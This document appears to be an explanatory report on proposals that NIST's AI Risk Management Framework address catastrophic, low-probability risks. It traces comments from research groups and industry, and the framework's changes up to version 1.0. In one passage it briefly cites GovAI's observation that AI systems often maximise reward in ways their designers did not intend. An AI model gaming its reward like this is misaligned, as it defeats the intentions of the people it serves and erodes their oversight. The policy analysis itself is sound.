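# Proposals to make the NIST AI Risk Management Framework address catastrophic risks

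## How NIST wrote the framework, and who asked it to cover catastrophes

The AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) is a voluntary guide for organisations that build, buy or use artificial intelligence and want to find and manage its risks. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published version 1.0 in January 2023, after about eighteen months of drafts, workshops and public comment. While NIST was writing it, a few research groups asked it to deal explicitly with harms that are improbable but very large or irreversible, and to say when a risk is too great to accept. The outcome of those requests depended largely on the kind of document Congress had ordered, and partly on how few people were making them.

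### The order from Congress

NIST, part of the US Department of Commerce, works on measurement, technical standards and testing. It has no power to regulate AI companies. It modeled the process for writing the AI framework on the one it had used for its voluntary cybersecurity and privacy guides.

The mandate comes from the defence authorisation act for 2021, one of the annual military policy laws to which Congress often attaches other measures. The relevant section, now in the U.S. Code, gave NIST's director two years from 1 January 2021 to work with companies and other agencies on "a voluntary risk management framework for trustworthy artificial intelligence systems". Congress required the framework to include guidelines for developing trustworthy systems, assessing them and mitigating their risks, as well as case studies and common definitions of words like safety, privacy and fairness.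 The framework also had to align with international standards where appropriate, and NIST could not require anyone to use particular products.

Catastrophe is not on that list. The closest terms are "safety" and the general phrase about mitigating risks, so NIST could choose under the law whether to cover extreme harms. Outsiders with a view on this had to argue for it in the public comments.

In the 2021 Federal Register notice that opened the process, NIST said it wanted a framework that was "risk-based, outcome-focused, voluntary, and non-prescriptive", based on consensus, and suitable for organisations of any size in any sector. A sentence asking developers to think about unlikely disasters would fit such a framework much better than a rule about when they must stop work.

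Although the framework is voluntary, Chaudhari (2022) pointed out in *NIST’s Artificial Intelligence Framework Should Address Low-Probability, High-Impact Risks* that insurers or courts might expect a developer to show reasonable use of it as part of due care. Chaudhari had earlier sent NIST an anonymous comment arguing that the framework should address low-probability, high-impact risks.

### What the framework consists of

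Version 1.0 has two parts. In the first, NIST discusses how to think about AI risk and what makes a system trustworthy. The second part, the core, sets out four functions, which is NIST's word for the four kinds of work that risk management involves. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI Response to NIST Concept Paper* (2022) reproduces early one-line definitions of them, with suggested edits, and the basic idea is simple enough:

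- Govern: set up the policies, procedures and responsibilities that the rest depends on.
- Map: understand the setting in which a system will work, and list the risks that go with it.
- Measure: analyse those risks, and quantify or track them where possible.
- Manage: decide which risks matter most and respond to them, by reducing, sharing, transferring or accepting them.

Suppose a hospital wants software that ranks emergency patients by urgency. Mapping would include noticing that the software may do worse with children, or that nurses may stop checking its rankings. Measuring would include testing how often it ranks a very sick patient near the bottom. Managing might mean adding a human check or not buying it. Governing means deciding who makes that choice and who answers for it.

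Each function divides into categories, which divide into numbered subcategories. Each subcategory describes an outcome an organisation should aim for. In the second draft, for instance, Map 5.1 dealt with identifying impacts and Manage 1.3 with responses to risks. Much of the detailed argument in the comments is about a few words in these subcategories.

A profile applies the framework to one technology, sector or use, and NIST encouraged organisations to write their own. The Playbook is an online companion that suggests actions for each subcategory, documentation to keep and further reading. NIST released a draft of it with the second draft of the framework. When people commented on the initial draft, NIST had only promised a companion, then called the Practice Guide, and several commenters said that much would depend on it.

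### Tail risk, catastrophic risk, risk tolerance

A tail risk is the risk of an improbable event that would do very great harm. A house fire is an everyday example. Most families will never have one, but most insure against it anyway.

A catastrophic risk is a risk of severe harm on the scale of a society or the world, such as a pandemic. Few of the comments give numbers, but UC Berkeley (2021) does. Its researchers borrowed a definition of global catastrophic risk from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković, which covers serious events of global scope that cause, for example, millions of deaths or trillions of dollars in economic loss.

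The two ideas overlap but are not the same. A house fire is improbable but ruins only one family, and a society-wide disaster need not be improbable. The commenters mostly worried about events that were both improbable and society-wide. NIST's own vocabulary could obscure the difference, because in its older guide to risk assessment a "catastrophic" effect can be major financial loss to a single organisation.

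Risk tolerance is how much risk an organisation is prepared to bear in pursuit of its aims. Someone who will drive to work in heavy rain but not on icy roads has a risk tolerance, even if they have never stated it. A risk framework can make the tolerance explicit and possibly set a limit on it. Whether NIST should set that limit was one of the issues commenters cared about most.

### From request to version 1.0

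NIST's *AI RMF Development* (2021), the agency's own chronology, covers an opening request for information and then the four texts of the framework. With the comment periods added, the order of events is this:

| Text | Published | Written comments | Workshop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for information | 29 July 2021 | to 19 August 2021, later 15 September | 19–21 October 2021 |
| Concept paper | 13 December 2021 | to 25 January 2022 | |
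| Initial draft | March 2022 | to 29 April 2022 | 29–31 March 2022 |
| Second draft | August 2022 | open in September 2022 | 18–19 October 2022 |
| Version 1.0 | 26 January 2023 | | |

NIST granted the extension in the first row because people had asked for more time. The official notice, the Federal Register's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2021), appeared five days after the original deadline. The extension mattered because the three groups concerned about catastrophic risks that answered the request all did so on 14 or 15 September, at the end of the extra time.

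NIST asked readers specific questions about the initial draft. Covington's *NIST Releases Draft AI Risk Management Framework for Public Comment* (2022) reports that the first was whether the framework appropriately covered and addressed AI risks. This gave anyone who thought it did not a chance to say so. They also had a specific complaint, because NIST had included a passage on catastrophic risk in the concept paper and then left it out of the initial draft.

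NIST released version 1.0 a little over three weeks after the statute's two-year deadline. It published the first complete Playbook on 30 March 2023.

### The groups that raised catastrophic risk

The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that works on the benefits and dangers of powerful technologies. In AI it is known for the Asilomar principles, a set of commitments on safe development that grew out of a workshop it organised in 2017. It wrote to NIST about the request for information, the concept paper and the initial draft. Unusually, a sentence from its first letter, *Response to the request for Information*, about managing low-probability, high-consequence effects appeared, lightly edited, in NIST's concept paper three months later.

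Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley were the most persistent commenters, writing in all four rounds, as they noted at the start of UC Berkeley's *Response to NIST AI RMF 2nd Draft and Initial Playbook* (2022). Anthony Barrett, a risk analyst at the university's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, was the contact for the 2022 letters on both drafts. Jessica Newman, who ran the AI Security Initiative at the same centre, and Brandie Nonnecke, who directed a technology policy lab, signed with him from the start. Dan Hendrycks, then a doctoral student in machine learning, answered the request for information with a separate group but had joined the Berkeley signatories by the time of the initial draft (Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues, *Response to NIST AI RMF Initial Draft*, 2022).

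Seth Baum commented once on behalf of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a small research organisation, in response to NIST's request for information. Baum asked NIST to put risks to society "front and center" and to consider catastrophic risks explicitly.

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) is a nonprofit in Oxford that began in 2018 inside the university's Future of Humanity Institute and became independent in 2021. Two staff members wrote its letter to NIST, *Comments on the Initial Draft of the NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (Schuett and Anderljung, 2022). The letter's first recommendation was to put more emphasis on improbable, high-impact risks.

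A group of researchers at the University of Cambridge and its Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence commented on the concept paper in *Response to NIST AI Risk Management Framework Concept Paper*, published by Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), which studies threats to the survival of humanity. They liked the concept paper, including its passage on catastrophic risk, and mainly advised NIST not to weaken it. Sam Hilton, a CSER affiliate who had led the British government's team on civil nuclear safety and worked on financial stability at the Treasury, commented separately on the initial draft. *Comments on AI Risk Management Framework Initial Draft* (Hilton, 2022) reflects that experience. Its recommendations are about alignment, misuse, independent audits and whistleblowing, and do not use the word "catastrophic".

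The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank often named among these commenters, is not on NIST's lists for the request for information, the initial draft or the second draft, and no submission from it on the concept paper has been found. People may be confusing it with Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, which has similar initials and did take part.

### A few letters among hundreds

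By NIST's count, the finished framework reflects about 400 sets of formal comments from more than 240 organisations. Most came from commenters whose main concern was not catastrophic risk. NIST's *Comments Received for RFI on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* has 106 entries, including ones from IBM, Microsoft, Deloitte, the American Hospital Association, the US Chamber of Commerce, NASA and many private individuals. NIST's *Comments on the 1st Draft of AI Risk Management Framework* (2022) has about ninety, from a similar mix. Four of these came from the Future of Life Institute, GovAI, the Berkeley group and Hilton.

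The groups described above had only a small presence among the commenters, and it had shrunk by the second draft. Only Berkeley appears in NIST's *Comments on the 2nd Draft of AI Risk Management Framework*. Several civil-liberties organisations are listed there, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the Electronic Frontier Foundation. The Recording Industry Association of America is on all three of these comment lists, while the Future of Life Institute is on two.

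The number of letters is a poor measure of influence, as shown by what happened to the institute's sentence in the concept paper. But NIST had promised a text based on consensus, and this was a minority concern.

In the spring of 2022, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good, posted *Begging, Pleading AI Orgs to Comment on NIST AI Risk* (2022). The user listed ten organisations that should comment before 29 April, including OpenAI, GovAI, Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, and two AI safety nonprofits, Redwood Research and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

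The user thought writing to NIST was worthwhile because government agencies often put its standards into their contracts. The tax authority, for example, had sought a facial recognition supplier that met one of them. Companies that want federal money then build to the standard, and may sell the same product to other customers. The user also thought that a few more letters could have some influence, since a recent federal consultation on AI research had drawn only 84 responses. The initial draft of the framework drew a similar number, about ninety.

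The appeal had modest results, if any. OpenAI and GovAI are on NIST's list for the initial draft, and the director of the Center for Human-Compatible AI signed the Berkeley letter. The other seven are absent from that list and the next one, though one of them, Credo AI, had answered the original request for information. It is also hard to tell who wrote to NIST because of the post. Barrett replied under it that the framework and related standards were already his main work, particularly where they touched on catastrophic risks, and that Berkeley had commented twice and was preparing a third letter. Barrett also invited anyone else drafting comments to get in touch and discuss them.

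That offer is relevant to the similarities between the letters. Berkeley and GovAI submitted their comments on the initial draft a day apart. Both asked NIST to restore the same passage from the concept paper, suggested the same section for it, and cited the same table in an older NIST guide as precedent. The previous September, Berkeley and the Future of Life Institute had both proposed "generality", meaning how widely a system can be applied, as a new thing to assess. Shared reading might account for much of this, since the field is small. Still, the letters probably represent fewer independent judgements than the number of organizations that sent them.

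## Identifying and weighing improbable but very large harms

An organisation that follows the AI RMF has to list what could go wrong with a system and then decide which of those risks deserve its attention. It may overlook rare disasters when making the list, or later dismiss them as too unlikely to address. The commenters wanted NIST to guard against both.

### Probability times consequence

Baum, writing for the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, suggested that NIST define the risk of an event as its probability within a stated period multiplied by its consequence if it happens. People in cybersecurity, engineering and public health often use some version of this formula. It suits improbable catastrophes because a very large consequence can make up for a very small probability.

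In a hypothetical example, a frequent fault has a 50% chance each year of costing $1 million, so its expected loss, the average over many such years, is $500,000. A rare disaster has a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of costing $10 billion, so its expected loss is $1 million. A manager who thinks only about what will probably happen this year would work on the frequent fault, even though the rare disaster is twice as important when measured by expected loss.

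Baum also wanted the consequence to include harm to society. Otherwise a company might count only the part of the $10 billion that it would have to pay itself. Chris McClean of the technology consultancy Avanade similarly expected, in notes on the initial draft of NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2022), that companies would ignore effects on people and society if they put AI risks into their registers of risks to the enterprise.

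The stated period matters because small probabilities accrue. If an event has a 1% chance of happening each year, the chance that it happens at least once in 30 years is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%. (This assumes that the yearly chance stays the same and that one year does not affect the next, which is doubtful for a technology that changes as fast as AI.)

The formula is much less help when nobody knows the probability. If the true chance of the rare disaster is 1 in 100,000, its expected loss falls to $100,000, a fifth of the frequent fault's. At 1 in 1,000, it rises to $10 million, twenty times the frequent fault's. For an event that has never happened, there may be no data to show which probability is closer to the truth. Baum conceded that many AI developers would be poorly equipped to estimate such probabilities, but thought they might be better at judging specific factors that make a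 disaster more likely or more severe.

Averages can also mislead when a harm cannot be undone. A company worth $5 billion can lose $1 million every other year indefinitely, but it would not survive the $10 billion loss, even if the other 9,999 years in the average passed without one. The Future of Life Institute came closest to this point in its 2021 letter, which called ignoring uncertain risks "especially negligent" where the harm could be irreversible and catastrophic. The letter cited the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who has argued for paying something to keep options open when a harm is irreversible. But irreversibility was a minor theme, and the word does not appear in Baum's comment or in the institute's two later letters.

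NIST had alarmed the institute by remarking in its request for information that some aspects of trustworthiness might not be "sufficiently developed" for the first version. NIST could leave out the least understood dangers for that reason. The institute wanted NIST at least to tell users about such risks, much as the Food and Drug Administration issues safety alerts. NIST later went some way towards this. The second draft of its *AI Risk Management Framework* (2022) has one subcategory about tracking risks that current techniques cannot easily assess, and another about documenting whatever an organisation decides not to measure. Both help organisations keep unquantified risks on record, provided that someone has already identified them.

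### How small risks add up

The institute worried as much about aggregate risk as about single disasters. Its example was a social media algorithm that recommends polarising content. Most users might be unaffected, but if 0.1% of users became radicalised, the effect on society could be large. If the platform had 100 million users, that would be 100,000 people. A test on 2,000 users would find about two such cases, which the testers could easily attribute to chance.

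When it commented on the initial draft, the Future of Life Institute turned this concern into a list of six types of risk. It wanted red teams, people who deliberately try to make a system fail, to look for each of them singly and in combination:

- Accumulated risk: small harms that build up over time into a major one.
- Accrued risk: a severe event that is improbable in the short term but becomes fairly likely over a longer period, as in the 30-year calculation above.
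- Correlation risk: harm from many users or copies of a system making related decisions, which tests of a single copy do not reveal.
- Latent risk: harm that is absent at release and appears when conditions change, people find new uses, or a larger version of the system gains new abilities.
- Compounding risk: harm that occurs only together with another problem or an unexpected combination of conditions.
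- Adversarial risk: harm that appears when someone, or some automated process, searches for inputs that cause it.

Correlated failures show why such a list is useful alongside the formula. If 1,000 hospitals each use different software to rank emergency patients, and each program has an independent 1% chance of failing on a given day, about ten hospitals have a failure each day, and their neighbours can probably take the patients. If all 1,000 hospitals instead use the same software with the same flaw, nothing fails on 99 days out of 100, and on the other day the software fails at every hospital at once. The expected number of failures is ten a day in both cases, so multiplying the probability by the number of hospitals shows no difference, although the shared flaw could cause a national emergency. The formula captures the difference only if the person applying it makes the consequence term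 reflect how much worse simultaneous failures are.

In 2021, UC Berkeley had raised the risk of correlated failures if several kinds of critical infrastructure shared general models. Schuett and Anderljung made a similar point for GovAI about foundation models, which are large pre-trained models that developers adapt for many products. A weakness in one of these models, such as poor cybersecurity, could spread to all the products built on it. Schuett and Anderljung said they were unsure how large such risks already were and what risk management could do about them.

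The six types overlap, since a latent flaw may also need an attacker to trigger it, but this is a small defect in a list meant as a reminder. NIST did not include the list in the framework.

### Systems without a known use

Hospital software has a purpose that an assessor can study, but a general-purpose system may have thousands of uses, and its developer will not have thought of them all. The Future of Life Institute argued in 2021 that the public easily finds uses a developer did not imagine, especially when the developer releases the system openly. It concluded that a risk calculation must not require certainty about how people will use a system. Berkeley researchers took the milder position that considering intended uses is necessary but not sufficient for risk assessment, and they wanted strategies that would work even if the developer had guessed the uses wrongly.

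It is unclear what a developer should assess instead. The institute suggested red-teaming and more guidance on "knowledge limits", NIST's term for a system detecting that it is outside the conditions it was designed for. Such detection would help honest users who ask too much of a system, but it would do little to stop someone who wants a harmful answer and can judge whether it is right.

In *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management*, Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues (2022) tried to write guidance that NIST or a developer could use directly. The Berkeley researchers revised the paper in February 2023, just after version 1.0 of the framework came out. They recommended that organisations identify risks from unintended uses and misuses, include "catastrophic-risk factors" in their assessments, identify and reduce harms to human rights, and report on the risk factors they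 find. They also proposed a separate profile for general-purpose AI, which Berkeley later wrote.

The risk factors are close to what Baum had suggested. A developer who cannot say whether the yearly chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000 may still be able to say whether one flaw could disable several critical industries. But a manager cannot tell from a list of factors how much to spend on them compared with, say, a bias problem that is already hurting customers.

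NIST relied more on past experience. Its second draft asked organisations to judge the likelihood of each impact from expected use, past uses of similar systems, public incident reports, feedback "or other data", and version 1.0 kept nearly the same wording. These sources suit common harms, but a disaster that has never happened has no incident reports, and a new kind of system may have no similar past uses. "Other data" could include expert judgement, but users have to know to look for it.

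### The passage on catastrophic risk

NIST's October 2021 summary of responses to its request for information already mentioned "Black-Swan" events, meaning rare events for which past experience gives little or no warning. Two months later, NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework Concept Paper* (2021) said that managing AI risks presents "unique challenges", and gave the example of evaluating effects that are long-term, improbable, systemic and high-impact. It said that people tackling "catastrophic risks to society" should consider both the aggregate risk from such effects and the need to align ever more powerful systems.

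NIST took this passage from the Future of Life Institute's first letter. It did not credit the institute, but two stretches of about twenty words are identical, which is very unlikely to be a coincidence. NIST changed the institute's "catastrophic or even existential risks" (existential risks are threats to humanity's survival) to "costly outcomes or catastrophic risks". It also removed "or general" from the institute's phrase about advanced or general AI systems. Most of the other resemblances between the letters and the later drafts amount to a word or two and prove little about who influenced whom.

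The Future of Life Institute (2022) welcomed the passage and thought that leaving these ideas out of the tool would do its users a disservice. The US policy committee of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM USTPC) also agreed with the passage. Its support is notable because the association is a professional society for computer scientists with no special interest in catastrophes.

The initial draft did not include the passage. NIST probably cut it on purpose, because the draft kept almost word for word the concept paper's next sentence, which describes the framework as an "initial attempt" to describe how AI risks differ from others. NIST did not mention the missing passage to reviewers, although it told them that it had left out the concept paper's "implementation tiers", a way of describing whether an organisation has adequate resources for managing risk, and invited comments on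 that.

NIST kept only one line about improbable events in the draft, writing that some AI risks may have a low probability in the short term "but have a ...". This wording is muddled because it seems to call the same risk both unlikely and likely. Perhaps NIST meant that the impacts would be severe. The Future of Life Institute commended the line anyway and asked NIST to restore the idea of catastrophic risk in version 1.0. Barrett and colleagues also pointed out that the idea was missing, and Schuett and Anderljung called it the draft's most important omission.

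The GovAI letter also cited a precedent in SP 800-30, NIST's 2012 guide to assessing risks to information systems. The guide's scale for rating how bad an event would be includes "severe or catastrophic" effects on organisations, individuals or the nation. This shows that NIST had already used the word, but it is a weaker precedent for what GovAI wanted, because a major financial loss qualifies for that rating. To make the scale useful for society-wide disasters, NIST would have had to add a higher rating.

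### What returned, and in what form

The second draft restored all four of the concept paper's adjectives and paired each with its opposite. NIST wrote that the effects of AI systems may be lasting or brief, likely or unlikely, widespread or confined to one place, and large or small, which covers every possible effect. The concept paper had used improbable and far-reaching effects as an example of what makes AI unusual. The second draft instead listed them among the things AI has in common with other technologies, and NIST kept that comparison in the executive summary of version 1.0.

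The comparison is fair but limited. Nuclear power and banking also have tail risks, and people in those industries work hard to manage them. But a company that hasn't thought about rare disasters will learn from this sentence only that some risks are rarer than others. The term "catastrophic risks" did reappear in the second draft and version 1.0, in a clause about when to stop developing a system.

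Baum had more success with the definition of risk. The initial draft defined risk through harm to an "entity" and did not list society as one, although NIST discussed societal risk elsewhere. The second draft defined risk as a composite measure of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences, and added society, the environment and the planet to the list of those who could be harmed. Version 1.0 has practically the same definition. It includes both parts of Baum's formula, probability and magnitude, and covers harm beyond the organisation. However, NIST did not say that the two parts should be multiplied, and it set no period for the probability.

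It also counted good consequences, which worried the Future of Life Institute. If a product would earn $5 million a year, a company could set that against the $1 million expected loss from the rare disaster in the earlier example and conclude that it had no risk to manage. The institute asked NIST to state that potential benefits and harms should not be offset against each other. NIST did not add such a rule.

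NIST's table of example harms changed as well. The initial draft had an entry for "harm to a system", illustrated by large-scale damage to the financial system or the global supply chain. Chaudhari thought this entry deserved particular attention because COVID-19 had shown the danger of not preparing for improbable disasters. Schuett and Anderljung feared that readers would take the phrase to mean damage to the AI system itself, and wanted foundation models added as an example. Version 1.0 uses the heading "Harm to an Ecosystem", which is harder to misread, and its examples include natural resources and the planet but not foundation models.

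In its letter, GovAI also wanted NIST to add "Misuse/Abuse" as a characteristic in its classification of risks, and "Alignment with Human Values and Intentions" as a guiding principle. Its examples of misuse were language models used to write fake news and drug-discovery systems used to find new toxins. On alignment, GovAI noted that AI systems often maximise their reward in ways their designers did not intend. It advised starting with the intentions of users or operators, since human values would be harder to put into practice.

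In the second draft, NIST replaced its earlier classification with a single list of characteristics of trustworthy AI, which includes neither misuse nor alignment. The drafts had mentioned "unexpected or adversarial use" of a model under security, and NIST added "(or abuse or misuse)" in version 1.0. The concept paper had named alignment, but it did not return as a goal. The closest provision is NIST's advice on being able to shut down or modify systems that depart from their intended function. This is useful when operators can see the departure and still have time to act, but alignment research largely aims to avoid having to rely on such intervention.

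### The case for a narrower scope

Amazon Web Services made some of the opposing arguments in its comments on the second draft. It kept NIST's sentence comparing AI risk to the risks of other technology, including the words about probability, and added that AI can correct unfair outcomes if it has proper controls. It objected to the "alarmist tone" of a passage on bias, and thought that too much attention to possible harms would hold back AI products. It also proposed a paragraph on low-risk systems, for which measuring properties like reliability and robustness might not be worth the cost.

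The point about cost is strong because the framework is meant for everybody. A shop that uses AI to sort customer emails should not have to consider the collapse of the power grid. Baum, who asked for sensitivity to rare disasters "especially for high-stakes AI applications", would probably have agreed.

The disagreement is over how to tell which systems are high-stakes. Amazon would sort them by use, but it also observed, in a comment on fairness, that the developer of a general-purpose product may not have a clear view of what customers will do with it. The Future of Life Institute made much the same observation and concluded that developers must plan for uses they cannot foresee. Amazon concluded that the customer who deploys the system is responsible for making it trustworthy in that setting. Amazon's approach works well for faults that depend on the setting but badly for a flaw that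 thousands of customers share, because each customer sees only a small part of the damage and usually cannot repair the model.

In the notes that open the initial and second drafts, NIST said it had incorporated the feedback it received, but did not explain why it had removed the catastrophic-risk passage or why it later restored parts of it in a different form. Amazon's comments cannot have prompted either change, because Amazon was responding to a draft in which NIST had already made both.

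## Risk tolerance and the decision to stop

An organisation that takes the risk of an unlikely disaster seriously still has to decide whether to continue. The Future of Life Institute wanted NIST to explain when organisations should stop, while trade associations wanted each organisation to decide for itself. NIST mostly sided with the trade associations, but it also added a sentence advising organisations to stop when catastrophic risks are present.

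### A class of unacceptable risks

The Future of Life Institute read NIST's concept paper as inviting each organisation to determine whether its own system was too risky to proceed with. In January 2022 the institute asked for a firmer approach, modelled on the German government's Data Ethics Commission, which had sorted algorithmic systems by risk. The institute pointed to systems so dangerous, even as prototypes, that they call for significant extra safeguards or a complete or partial ban.

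The institute wanted NIST to describe a similar class of products and methods, and perhaps to publish an explicit list. Its examples were physical and cyber weapons, AI-powered viruses and hacking tools, and recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves itself and the improved version repeats the process. Because recursive self-improvement is a method of building AI, a developer could fall into the class before it had a product to sell.

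The institute knew that NIST could not ban anything, but in April it argued that NIST could declare such uses and methods unacceptable and so "create a negative stigma" around them. That might work, since companies care about their reputations. But a list would need exceptions, because the US government buys weapons and security teams use hacking tools to find weaknesses in their own networks. The institute did not propose any exceptions.

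In both letters, the Future of Life Institute also asked for clear guidance on when to stop developing a system or withhold its release, but it proposed no criteria. In April it added that a system which exceeds its developer's risk tolerance should typically go back for improvement until it is within the limit. It reasoned that developers will cross most thresholds while they are still building prototypes, and that research departments might adopt the framework earlier if NIST made this clear. It also wanted NIST to specify that a shutdown could be temporary or permanent.

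Redesign is a sensible response when hospital software ranks too many patients wrongly, but it is a worse response to recursive self-improvement because further development is itself the danger. Someone would still have to decide which kind of case they faced.

The institute expected commercial pressure to make companies focus on a system's benefits, so it wanted them to record how they had weighed benefits against harms. This is compatible with its objection to netting, or offsetting one against the other, if the record lists benefits and harms separately. Separate entries also show who bears the harm, since a company's shareholders may benefit while other people face the risk.

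### Vague thresholds and independent checks

In the initial draft, NIST defined thresholds as values that trigger a response, such as an error rate above which someone must act. Schuett and Anderljung found this discussion "too vague" and asked for a few examples. In notes on NIST's draft, Chris McClean of Avanade gave the example of a customer service chatbot that angers people. The company can count how many ask for a human each day, and a manager might start a review when the number reaches 20. Nobody can count society-wide disasters this way, so a threshold for them has to be based on warning signs or an estimated probability.

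Schuett and Anderljung liked one passage, in which NIST wrote that some risks raise the question of whether to build or deploy a system at all, and asked NIST to keep it unchanged. They feared that companies would release unsafe systems because of the money already spent on developing them.

Schuett and Anderljung also feared that organisations would treat the framework as a box-ticking exercise, especially for improbable, high-impact risks. NIST had advised organisations to evaluate periodically whether the framework was helping them, and the two wanted it to name a mechanism for doing so. They suggested internal audit, a unit many companies already have, which independently checks how well others in the organisation are managing risk.

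Hilton wanted an independent reviewer to audit an organisation's risk analysis, its plans and its decision-making about risk. The reviewer would be the last of three lines of defence, after the people who own the risk and senior management. Hilton also recommended whistleblowing arrangements, executives with enough expertise to make the decisions, and risk plans that an organisation could justify to outsiders.

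Such checks matter more for rare disasters than for common faults. A company that ignores a 1% yearly risk of disaster will look right in 99 years out of 100. It will seldom learn of its mistake from experience, so somebody has to examine its reasoning.

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) includes part of what the commenters asked for. NIST asks that regular assessments involve internal experts who did not build the system "and/or" independent assessors, so a company can follow the advice without involving anyone from outside. It asks executives to take responsibility for decisions about risk, but not to have the relevant expertise. It kept the advice on periodic evaluation but did not specify internal audit or mention whistleblowing.

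### The case for letting each organisation choose

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2021) argued that a prescriptive, one-size-fits-all framework would suit AI badly because the technology has many uses, many of which improve routine business processes and could do little harm. Some industries already have rules. Banks, for instance, follow guidance on managing the risks of their models, and the Chamber did not want NIST to duplicate it. In its letter on the second draft, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2022) supported organisations "defining their own risk tolerance".

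The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), which represents large technology companies, wrote that applying the same requirements to hiring systems and systems that detect factory defects would burden organisations and hinder innovation (ITI, 2022). The same objection applies to risk tolerance, because any single limit that NIST chose would be wrong for most users. An error rate of 2% might be excellent for spotting scratched phone cases but terrible for deciding which emergency patients can wait.

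NIST also had to write for organisations under different legal regimes, and it had no power to enforce a limit. In the second draft, NIST called the framework "law- and regulation-agnostic" and stressed that it was not a compliance mechanism. A company that disliked a limit could ignore the whole framework, including its useful advice on testing and documentation. This is probably the best reason for NIST not to have set a limit.

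Both associations wanted organisations to compare an AI system with the people whose work it would do. Suppose that nurses misjudge 5% of emergency patients and a program misjudges 3%. A hospital that tolerates no more than 2%, and so rejects the program, will leave its patients worse off. NIST added a paragraph on human baselines to version 1.0. The comparison is less reassuring for very large harms, because a program can make the same mistake in 1,000 hospitals at once and a nurse cannot.

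In its comments on the second draft, the industry group ITI repeated its view that a lack of data should not justify halting all use or development of a technology. It asked NIST to state that being unable to measure a risk does not mean the risk is high. NIST wrote in version 1.0 that it does not mean the risk is either high or low, which is fairer to both sides.

NIST had listed avoiding a risk among the possible responses to it. In risk management, this usually means giving up the activity that causes the risk, for example by deciding not to release a dangerous system. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's objection to the word "avoiding" was weaker because it took the word as a demand for systems with no risk, which it rightly called infeasible. NIST kept the word in version 1.0.

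ITI, a leading technology lobby, repeatedly asked for criteria to help organisations set risk thresholds, and complained that the second draft still lacked them. It opposed only a list in which NIST itself labelled certain uses high-risk. ITI and GovAI therefore agreed that NIST had given organisations too little help in setting thresholds.

The argument for flexibility is weakest when the people who choose the risk tolerance are not the people who would be harmed. A company can reasonably decide how much of its own money to risk, but it has a much weaker claim to decide how large a chance of mass death the public should bear. Hilton gave the related example of a trading algorithm that may be low-risk when a small part of the market uses it but high-risk when a large part does, and whose use should perhaps be restricted for that reason. A trading firm that considers only its own tolerance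 could miss this risk.

### Tolerance and stopping in version 1.0

NIST's position on risk tolerance hardly changed between the initial draft and version 1.0. In the initial draft, NIST declined to prescribe "risk thresholds or values". In the second draft and version 1.0, it wrote that the framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance", because the acceptable level of risk depends on the context and the use. NIST advises organisations to follow any limits in existing regulations, industry guidelines or professional requirements. Where there are none, it advises them to define a "reasonable" tolerance, but it does not explain what would be reasonable.

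NIST also concedes that a risk management framework may not be ready for use where people cannot yet agree on a risk tolerance. This matters for catastrophic risk, where agreement is especially hard to reach.

The advice to stop comes a page later, in the passage on prioritisation. NIST writes that where a system presents unacceptable levels of risk, "development and deployment should cease in a safe manner" until the organisation can manage the risks sufficiently. Its examples are cases where significant negative impacts are imminent, severe harms are already occurring, or "catastrophic risks are present". The last example matters most here because it covers a disaster that may never happen. The advice applies to development as well as deployment, so an organisation could not follow it by withholding a product while continuing to build it. The qualification "in a safe manner" is sensible,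 since a hospital that switched off its software without warning might endanger patients.

NIST did not include this sentence in the initial draft's discussion of thresholds, where it only raised the question of whether to build such a system. It added the sentence in the second draft in August 2022, four months after the Future of Life Institute's second request for guidance on stopping. The timing suggests the request may have influenced NIST, although the wording is not the institute's. UC Berkeley researchers agreed with the sentence and asked NIST to keep it.

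NIST kept the advice to stop work, with two important changes. The second draft applied the advice to systems that present "the highest risk", while version 1.0 applies it to "unacceptable negative risk levels". The new wording is more sensible in one way, because a company's riskiest system may still be harmless, but it raises the question of who decides what is unacceptable. NIST also replaced "mitigated" with "managed" in the condition for resuming work. Elsewhere, version 1.0 lists accepting a risk as one way to respond to it. NIST surely did not mean that a company could resume work by accepting a catastrophic risk, but it did not rule this out.

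Several outcomes in the core turn these passages into tasks:

| Outcome | What the organisation should do |
|---|---|
| Govern 2.3 | Have its executives take responsibility for decisions about risk |
| Map 1.5 | Determine and document its risk tolerances |
| Measure 2.6 | Show that a system is safe to deploy, that the remaining risk is within tolerance and that it can fail safely |
| Manage 1.1 | Decide whether development or deployment should proceed |
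| Manage 1.4 | Document the remaining risks to buyers and end users |
| Manage 2.4 | Be able to override or deactivate systems that depart from their intended use |

These give an organisation a workable procedure for stopping, but none of them mentions catastrophic risk, and NIST lets users select the outcomes they want. Manage 2.4 also covers only systems that perform in ways "inconsistent with intended use", which excludes a system that is dangerous because it works exactly as its developer intended. Map 1.5 provides some of the documentation the Future of Life Institute wanted, but an organisation can record its risk tolerance there without giving reasons.

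### Two developers with the same risk

Two hypothetical developers, Alder and Birch, have very similar systems. Each estimates a 1-in-100,000 chance per year that its system will cause a disaster that kills a million people. Alder will tolerate a yearly chance of up to 1 in a million of such a disaster, while Birch will tolerate up to 1 in 10,000. No law or industry guideline sets a limit for either developer.

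If Alder and Birch follow all the framework's outcomes, both will document their tolerance, estimate the risk and compare the two. Alder's risk is ten times its limit, so Alder should make the system safer or not deploy it. Birch's risk is a tenth of its limit, so Birch can proceed if its executives take responsibility. It would also have to document the remaining risk for its buyers and users, though most of the million potential victims might be neither.

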